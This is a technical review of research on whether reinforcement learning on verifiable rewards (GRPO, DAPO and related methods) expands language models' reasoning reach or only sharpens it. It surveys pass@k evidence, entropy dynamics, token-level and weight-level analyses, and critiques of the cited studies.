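A trained model that solves more problems on its first attempt may have learned something new, or it may only be more reliable at what it could already do. The debate often mixes up three claims. One is that reinforcement learning can't reinforce an answer with zero probability, which is true but weak, since no text has a probability of exactly zero. A stronger claim is that training doesn't expand the set of problems a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. Some researchers also doubt that training can teach a model to combine its skills in ways it couldn't before.

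### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to measure practical reach. They sampled $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and used this estimate:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They compared four models with versions that another project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The four were Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The six tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, and the largest $k$ was 128 or 1,024.

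The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them on every test as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, even models with a large initial lead, such as DAPO's, eventually fell behind. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

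A simple example with two problems shows how one model can win at pass@1 and lose at pass@100:

| Model | Pass rate, problem A | Pass rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| trained | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts. The trained model is ten times better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

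To see when such losses occur, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

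Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Five other algorithms produced models with pass@256 between 67.0 and 69.7 on new problems, close to the base model's. So the fall in pass@256 in this experiment came mostly from continuing to train after most of the pass@1 gain.

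### Could the base model have written the same solutions?

Average scores don't show whether the trained model solves different problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which were among the base model's 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, one of which the starting model had not solved.

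Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities at the lower end of the range for the base model's own solutions. The researchers conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

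That conclusion is too strong for this measure, because an average over tokens can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose the base model assigns high probability to every token in a 1,000-token solution except two, which each get a probability of only 0.001. Those two tokens raise the perplexity by about 1.4%, but they make the whole solution a million times less likely. A new combination of familiar steps could produce this pattern if the text within each step is likely but the choice of which step comes next is not.

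Less varied output only partly explains why the trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's at large $k$. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower at large $k$.

Pass@k can also show that training has expanded the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from successful solutions worked out by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every $k$ in the comparison. GRPO, by contrast, has to find successes among the model's own rollouts.

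### Lucky answers

A large number of attempts also gives a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct and complete. (Their theorem about GRPO favouring correct chains is a separate argument.)

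The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by the DAPO team, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each chain of reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model did better at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model. On MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, the difference was small because the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics questions and free-form answers, whereas DAPO's training used only mathematics questions with whole-number answers.

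The AIME results are evidence that training extended the model's practical reach, at least if reach means producing a sound solution. But they conflict with manual checks by Yue and colleagues. Their 7-billion-parameter base model solved seven very hard AIME problems, and in five of the six clear cases, at least one of its chains of reasoning was sound. The trained model had a sound chain in four of six. Yue and colleagues also removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could occasionally guess their answers without reasoning, and the base model still overtook the trained one on the other 18.

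The manual checks cover very few problems, and the larger comparison depends on a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly approves 2% of flawed solutions, a model that writes 50 flawed solutions to a problem, all reaching the right answer, has a 64% chance of getting credit for it. The judge could also favour the trained model if that model writes out more of its steps, because a sound solution with gaps counts as incomplete. Wen and colleagues tried stricter and more lenient ways of combining the judge's verdicts, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

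Lucky answers also can't easily explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. The strongest evidence on this point comes from formal proofs.

### Rare correct proofs

In Lean, software checks every step of a proof, so a model can't earn a reward with invalid reasoning. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a DeepSeek model to prove theorems in Lean, with 32 attempts per theorem. Training raised the success rate when the model got up to 16 attempts, but the starting model still did better when both got hundreds. Because Lean checked the proofs, the starting model's lead here can't be explained by invalid reasoning that was counted as correct.

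The problem was that GRPO almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely, although it usually did so for the most probable ones. The researchers found this by ranking the rollouts for each of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the starting model. Similarly, in the earlier two-strategy calculation, a plain policy gradient was very slow to strengthen a rare strategy.

Rare proofs matter most for success over many attempts. Raising a pass rate of 50% by a fifth adds 10 points to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@512. Raising a pass rate of 1 in 512 by a fifth adds only 0.04 points to pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%.

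He and colleagues therefore introduced an unlikeliness reward, which pays more for a valid proof if the model was less likely to write it:

$$r_i=R_i\left(1-\beta\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the number of rollouts, $\beta$ is 0.25, and the rank is 0 for the most probable rollout. If only the most and least probable of eight rollouts are correct, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.97. Their advantages are then +1.42 and +2.00, whereas both would be +1.73 if the reward were just $R_i$. Invalid proofs still get a reward of 0, however improbable they are.

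Making more passes over each batch of rollouts also helped. Once the common proofs reach the clipping limit, later updates act mainly on the rarer ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each method solved in 32 attempts:

| Method | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| starting model, no updates | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes per batch and a stronger KL penalty | 8,008 |
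| the same, plus the unlikeliness reward | 8,065 |

Each theorem came up only once, so the model wasn't retrying theorems it had already trained on. In a larger run with the unlikeliness reward, pass@128 on held-out theorems rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard test, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. The method also slightly reduced success on the first one or two attempts compared with ordinary GRPO. A stronger KL penalty by itself kept reach from declining but did little to increase it.

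These results suggest that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve in practice, but they also support Yue and colleagues' observation that ordinary GRPO often narrows it.

### Gains hidden by losses

A model can improve on some problems even when its average pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. To separate the gains from the losses, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked individual problems from three held-out tests (976 problems in total) while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026).

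| Problems | Number | After 2 passes through the training set | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model failed all 256 attempts | 265 | 70 solved | 38 solved |
| base model succeeded at least once | 711 | not given here | 152 no longer solved |

Many of the apparent gains are weak evidence of new abilities. A problem counts as solved if any of 256 sampled answers is correct, and 43 of the 70 early gains rest on one correct answer. If training hadn't changed the model's pass rate, a single correct answer among the two models' 512 answers would be equally likely to come from the base model or the trained one. Five correct answers would all come from the trained model only 3% of the time, but just three problems had that many. Drawing another 256 answers from the base model would show how many problems become "solved" without any training.

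Chance would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it can't explain 152 losses and 38 gains. The base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining, meaning further updates on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts on a problem succeeds and that matches the true pass rate, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about $10^{-15}$. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. Between the 5th and 20th training passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another competition-style test, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

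The problem may be worse in this run than in ordinary GRPO training, because the run used a plain policy gradient, which can keep reinforcing answers to a question even when all eight are correct. GRPO ignores such groups, but it also reduced pass@256, from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025.

In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would normally assign these rollouts zero advantage, so they gave every failure a negative reward. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests, even though the updates never reinforced a correct solution. Some of these problems were already within the model's reach. A model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem still fails eight times in a row 87% of the time, so some of the gain may come from strengthening rare solutions that the model already had.

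They then developed a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts and ignores those with four or more. The table gives pass@256:

| Test | Base model | Plain policy gradient | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

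The method raised pass@1 on all four tests without reducing the base model's reach, but it mostly did not extend that reach. The only large increase, on AIME 2025, was three of 30 problems in a single training run. Simply stopping after five passes also avoided much of the loss of reach.

### Learning hard problems at the expense of easy ones

Training only on hard problems can cause a different kind of loss. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In pre-training, they made the frequency of the $i$-th most common digit proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, so the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit.

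Training on common digits or on an even mixture reduced pass@k. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Pass@k didn't fall in networks that started with random parameters. Nguyen and colleagues call the pre-trained networks' problem primacy bias, meaning that a model relies too much on what it learned first. The features from pre-training suit the common digits, and reinforcement learning changes them very little.

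A digit recogniser doesn't reason, so this experiment illustrates a possible cause but doesn't show what happens in language models. The researchers do report a similar trade-off in language models trained on easy and hard reasoning problems. Training on a mix of the two mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Performance on hard problems improved more slowly, but training on them did the most to extend the range of problems the models could solve. Too much training on hard problems made the models lose ability on easy ones.

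This could explain why results differ between subjects. A model has little to forget on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, so progress on hard examples shows up in pass@k. In mathematics, where Qwen models start out strong, forgetting can hide the same progress.

*ProRL* (2025), one of the results this account tries to explain, trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks than most earlier projects. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer training can improve coverage on artificial reasoning tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns but also some loss of pass@k. *ProRL* suggested that earlier runs had covered only one subject and stopped before the model could explore properly. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve coverage, since pass@256 kept falling as training continued in the run on olympiad problems.

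### Worked examples and partial credit

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, showing it solutions is one way to make progress. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeated a three-step cycle three times. They first used 256 samples per problem to find problems at or beyond the model's limit. Next, they fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 of these problems with solutions written by a teacher model. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

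Across five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary GRPO. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, counting each problem separately for each model. After training, they solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so 38 others must have gone from solved to unsolved.

This is evidence that teaching combined with reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice, but not that the reward alone did so. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, which would help separate the two effects.

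The starting scores also raise doubts. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scores 15.2% on MATH-500 before training, although Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge competition solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 9.2%, but Wu and colleagues measured 32.5%. Perhaps the models often hit the length limit or wrote answers that the checker couldn't read. If so, some "unsolved" problems needed a clearer answer rather than better reasoning. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores, 63.9% and 46.1%, for the same trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. Its pass@256 scores are more consistent.

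Partial credit can help a model reach an answer that it would almost never write. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Before reinforcement learning, they used fine-tuning to make the quotation more or less likely. When only the full quotation earned a reward, models that already produced it regularly learned quickly, and those that almost never produced it learned nothing. An unmodified Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of writing the quotation, made no progress for 40 steps but then succeeded. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed.

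These results agree with the coverage requirement, but the threshold depends on the number of rollouts and the length of the run. At a pass rate of 0.5%, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success about 8% of the time, so a longer run might have worked.

Clay and colleagues also used a reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so an attempt with half the quotation right earns more than one with none of it. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. For a problem from AIME 2025, they designed a similar reward that gave credit for any of five steps towards the solution.

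This is consistent with the claim about zero probability, because the model still samples every text it learns from. Each partial success makes the next one more likely. This case is also much easier than discovering an unknown proof, because whoever designed the reward already knew the quotation or the steps of the solution.

### Combining known skills

Training on easier problems can teach a model to solve a harder problem that it almost never solved before, even if it receives no reward on the harder problem, as long as both require the same skill. Suppose that a model can carry out each operation in a chain but links it correctly to the next only 30% of the time. A problem with eight links then has a pass rate of $0.3^8$, or about 0.007%, and a pass@256 of 1.7%. A problem with two links has a pass rate of 9%, so GRPO will often sample both correct and incorrect answers to learn from.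 If training on two-link problems raises the success rate per link to 80%, the pass rate on eight-link problems rises to 17%, and pass@256 to nearly 100%.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and others, 2025) tested this kind of learning directly. A model first learned individual functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for applying one function to the result of another. It learned to combine functions in ways it hadn't seen and to handle chains of more than two, although it had practised only shorter ones. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability.

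Two experiments described earlier support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues enabled a small model to solve longer word problems than it could before, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' models solved new problems by merging known steps into valid shortcuts.

This is better evidence than any of the AIME results that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of skills, because the researchers controlled what the models had learned beforehand. For these tasks, it also shows that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve in practice. But the tasks have simple rules that apply at any length, whereas a hard AIME problem may require an idea that no easier problem teaches.

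## What changes inside the model?

Training that makes a model more reliable or teaches it to combine skills must change something inside the model. Researchers have looked for that change in the tokens the model chooses, its internal activity and its weights. Comparing a model before and after training gives only correlational evidence, because many things change while accuracy rises. Showing that one of these changes causes the improvement requires an intervention, such as making the change in the starting model, undoing it in the trained model or blocking it during training.

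### Tokens where the model is undecided

Entropy can be measured at a single token position as well as over a whole answer, and is high where several next tokens are plausible. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. A 60–40 choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", and those with the lowest were mainly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

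To find out which tokens matter for learning, they trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO but used only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each batch:

| Model size | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, uncertain fifth | Average of six tests, all tokens | Average of six tests, uncertain fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3 | 34.6 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 14 billion | 45.2 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
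| 32 billion | 55.8 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other four fifths of tokens, the less uncertain ones, worked much worse. This is causal evidence that most of the useful learning signal comes from the uncertain tokens, at least in Qwen models. A Llama model showed the same pattern, but its AIME scores were so low that Wang and colleagues find the result less convincing.

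Dropping the discarded tokens did no harm because most of them would have contributed little to the gradient anyway. A model gives each token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. The small gradients don't explain why the larger models improved, but Wang and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently reduces exploration.

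### Swapping tokens between models

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two models trained from it, at each position in the trained models' answers. The probabilities were nearly identical at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO, and at over 83% for DAPO's model. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

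One model then wrote an answer, and the other chose the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount.

| Main writer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
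| DAPO | base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

These swaps show that a small share of token choices accounts for the gain. A base model that follows the trained model wherever they clearly disagree is almost the same as the trained model, so we'd expect its accuracy to recover. The small number of swaps needed is more informative. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the gain didn't depend on one or two decisive words.

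In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found similar sparsity on MATH-500. The trained and base models preferred different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever they disagreed restored the trained model's accuracy exactly, but this was guaranteed because both models always picked their most likely token. Better evidence that the trained model's specific choices matter comes from a control, in which random substitutes from the base model's 20 most likely tokens didn't help.

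Most of these changes happened where the base model was uncertain, which fits Wang and colleagues' result. However, DAPO's model also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly selects among options the model already has, and that a much cheaper method can do the same. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 answers to each of 50 problems that the model sometimes solves. Where the model is uncertain about the next token, the method makes tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. Elsewhere, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer raised the average score on six tests from 35.1% to 47.2% for about \$5. Two public models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of \$600 and \$6,300.

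ReasonMaxxer is described as free of reinforcement learning, but it rewards the model's own correct answers and uses the same normalised advantages as GRPO. It is essentially a policy gradient on one fixed batch of rollouts. The result suggests that a very short training run can be enough, but it doesn't show that a model can do without rewards. Some of the comparisons may understate the older models' performance. SimpleRL's 32-billion-parameter model scores 6.7% on AIME 2024 in the ReasonMaxxer paper but 25.5% in *Sparse but Critical*.

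### Does higher accuracy use up entropy?

Uncertain tokens let the rollouts in a group take different routes, so a model that loses entropy gives GRPO fewer mixed groups to learn from. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted this relation between test performance $R$ and policy entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, for example, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.27 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the formula predicts a maximum accuracy of $b-a$.

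Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. They found that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain.

The relation between entropy and accuracy is a correlation. Both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth formula could fit them even if neither caused the other. In the random-reward experiments by Chen and colleagues, accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell.

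There is a better-supported explanation of why entropy falls. For a single position, let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of token $a$ and $z_a$ its logit. The entropy changes with the logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=-\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)$$

Multiplying by the change in each logit, $\Delta z_a$, and adding over all tokens gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

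The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely tokens. As *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives, a policy-gradient update with step size $\eta$ and advantage $A(a)$ has $\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, so

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the more likely token leads to the right answer, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8, the covariance is 0.071, and entropy falls by about $0.071\eta$. If the other token leads to the right answer, entropy rises by the same amount. A model that is already fairly good usually favours the better option, so entropy mostly falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training.

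The rule doesn't include clipping, which also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it. This explains why DAPO's looser upper limit helps a model keep more varied outputs.

### Keeping the model's options open

Cui and colleagues tried to slow the loss by restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the methods in a training library, gives these averages over seven mathematics tests:

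| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with a higher upper clip | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where ordinary GRPO settled, and still scored better. So the formula may describe runs in which entropy falls freely, but it doesn't determine how much entropy every model must lose to gain accuracy.

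More entropy isn't always better, though. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that in a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B, the higher upper clipping bound kept entropy from collapsing, but performance still stalled later. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes some runs in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that entropy over the whole run matters more than entropy at the end. Runs that lost entropy early performed worse, while differences in entropy only in the last few steps had little effect. They propose two self-adjusting methods to keep entropy near a target. REPO changes the advantages, and ADAPO changes the clipping limits. Both improved accuracy when the trainer reused rollouts for several updates, and the models could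 still learn well on a new task.

They also found an accidental cause of entropy loss. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before calculating the ratio of new to old probability. On average, this makes the ratio too high, so tokens whose probability is rising reach the upper clipping limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling reach the lower limit too late. Using full precision for these outputs removes the bias. With the precision fixes alone, their model completed 79% of the standard tasks in AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps.

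### Attention heads that come and go

A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) estimated which heads contribute to a model's reasoning before and after training, and compared the results. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit (the set of components that contribute to its reasoning) but not in the base model's.

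Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained many such heads during supervised fine-tuning and kept most of them. Under GRPO, it gained fewer and later lost many of them, and the number of heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that keeps useful heads and prunes the others, but the matching curves show only a correlation.

Interventions on these heads gave mixed results. Halving the output of heads from an early GRPO circuit in the base model lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3%, a drop of only three problems, but raised it from 56% to 63% on MATH and from 38.5% to 42.1% on AMC. Since the change was made in the base model, the supposedly emergent heads must already have had some effect before GRPO training. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, switching off its reasoning heads raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 40.0%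 to 53.3%.

These experiments show that particular attention heads affect accuracy, but they don't show that GRPO builds a dedicated reasoning circuit. The memory-retrieval circuit that Yan and colleagues reported after training with random rewards is similarly uncertain.

### Does the model get better at recognising mistakes?

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes in how a model represents errors. They tested 13 checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K word problems. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect these errors from the model's internal activity.

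Bangera and Gupta scored the probes by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the added-3 error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, a variation within statistical uncertainty. It was similarly flat for two other kinds of error. By contrast, a probe told early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but hardly better than chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changed the model's outputs without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

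This result is narrow. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study would miss any earlier change. After that checkpoint, accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which leaves little improvement to explain. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information it detects, so a model could represent a mistake equally well throughout training but learn to correct it more often.

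Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found neurons (single numbers in the model's internal state) that help predict whether the model will succeed. Before the model began its answer, a probe using under 1% of a layer's neurons predicted success about as well as one using all of them.

A trained Qwen2.5-7B model scored 75.2% on MATH-500. Switching off the most predictive 1% of neurons in one early layer at a time lowered the score to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while switching off random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of these layers, switching off the predictive neurons also lowered scores on other reasoning tests but barely affected factual recall.

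The model needs these neurons, but they may do more than predict success. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity. Removing such highly active neurons could disrupt many calculations at once. Xu and colleagues also found success-predicting neurons in ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the experiments don't show that reinforcement learning creates them.

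### Few weights appear to change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% stayed the same and about 94 billion parameters changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

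After an ordinary run, the researchers also returned to the starting model and repeated the training, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. The second model was nearly identical to the first and scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the first. So the other parameters didn't need to change, although the researchers had to complete a full run to identify them.

Much of this sparsity comes from number formats. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the stored value changes. If each update moves it by 0.000001, that takes about 80 updates in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that the gradients themselves are dense, and cites evidence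 that the sparsity disappears with full 32-bit training.

Rounding may be only part of the explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding makes an existing pattern easier to see. The visible updates fall on the weights that matter most to a matrix's main components less often than chance would predict. If training changes those components little, this might contribute to the primacy bias that Nguyen and colleagues found in pre-trained networks.

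### One direction or many?

A sparse update can still have high rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that is nonzero everywhere on its diagonal and zero elsewhere is 99.98% zeros, but it has full rank, meaning it can't be written as a sum of fewer than 4,096 rank-one matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates they examined had over 99% of the maximum possible rank.

Yet one component of each weight update may produce most of the improvement in mathematics. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that the strongest component, scaled up to the size of the full update, gives nearly all of the reasoning gain. This is consistent with the finding that updates have nearly full rank, because rank counts weak components as well as strong ones. It also fits the earlier gains from training just 13 parameters.

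Ye and colleagues trained models on Countdown and, every ten steps, discarded everything except the strongest component. Training rewards were much lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They suggest the other components mostly help the model earn rewards on its training questions, an effect they call implicit reward overfitting.

They also believe that these weaker components preserve other abilities. When they kept only the enlarged strongest component of one trained Qwen2.5-7B model, its score fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on SafetyBench and from 78.2% to 74.6% on an instruction-following test. But before reinforcement learning, when the model had none of the update, it scored 78.3% and 78.7%, so the damage could come from enlarging the strongest component rather than from removing the others. If that component originally made up a tenth of the update's squared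 size, restoring the full size would make it about 3.2 times as large. Testing the component at its original size would help separate the two explanations.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

How much a model changes internally is a poor predictor of how much its ability changes. In Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, training on meaningless prompts changed the weights about as much as training with a maths template, but affected the model's answers far less.

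Small changes can also add up over a long solution. Suppose a solution depends on 30 choices, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 90% to 98%. If the choices are independent and one mistake ruins the answer, the pass rate rises from 4% to 55%. The starting model already had a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so the improvement looks like better reliability at something it could already do.

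With 300 choices, a model that gets each right 90% of the time would succeed about twice in 100 trillion attempts. At 99% per choice, it would succeed in 5% of attempts. A small change at each choice thus lets the model solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Real models can sometimes recover from a bad choice, which makes the contrast less extreme.

For the same reason, it means little that nearly every token a trained model prefers was already among the base model's five most likely. The DAPO experiment swapped 280 tokens, and five options at each of 280 positions allow about $10^{196}$ different sequences of choices.
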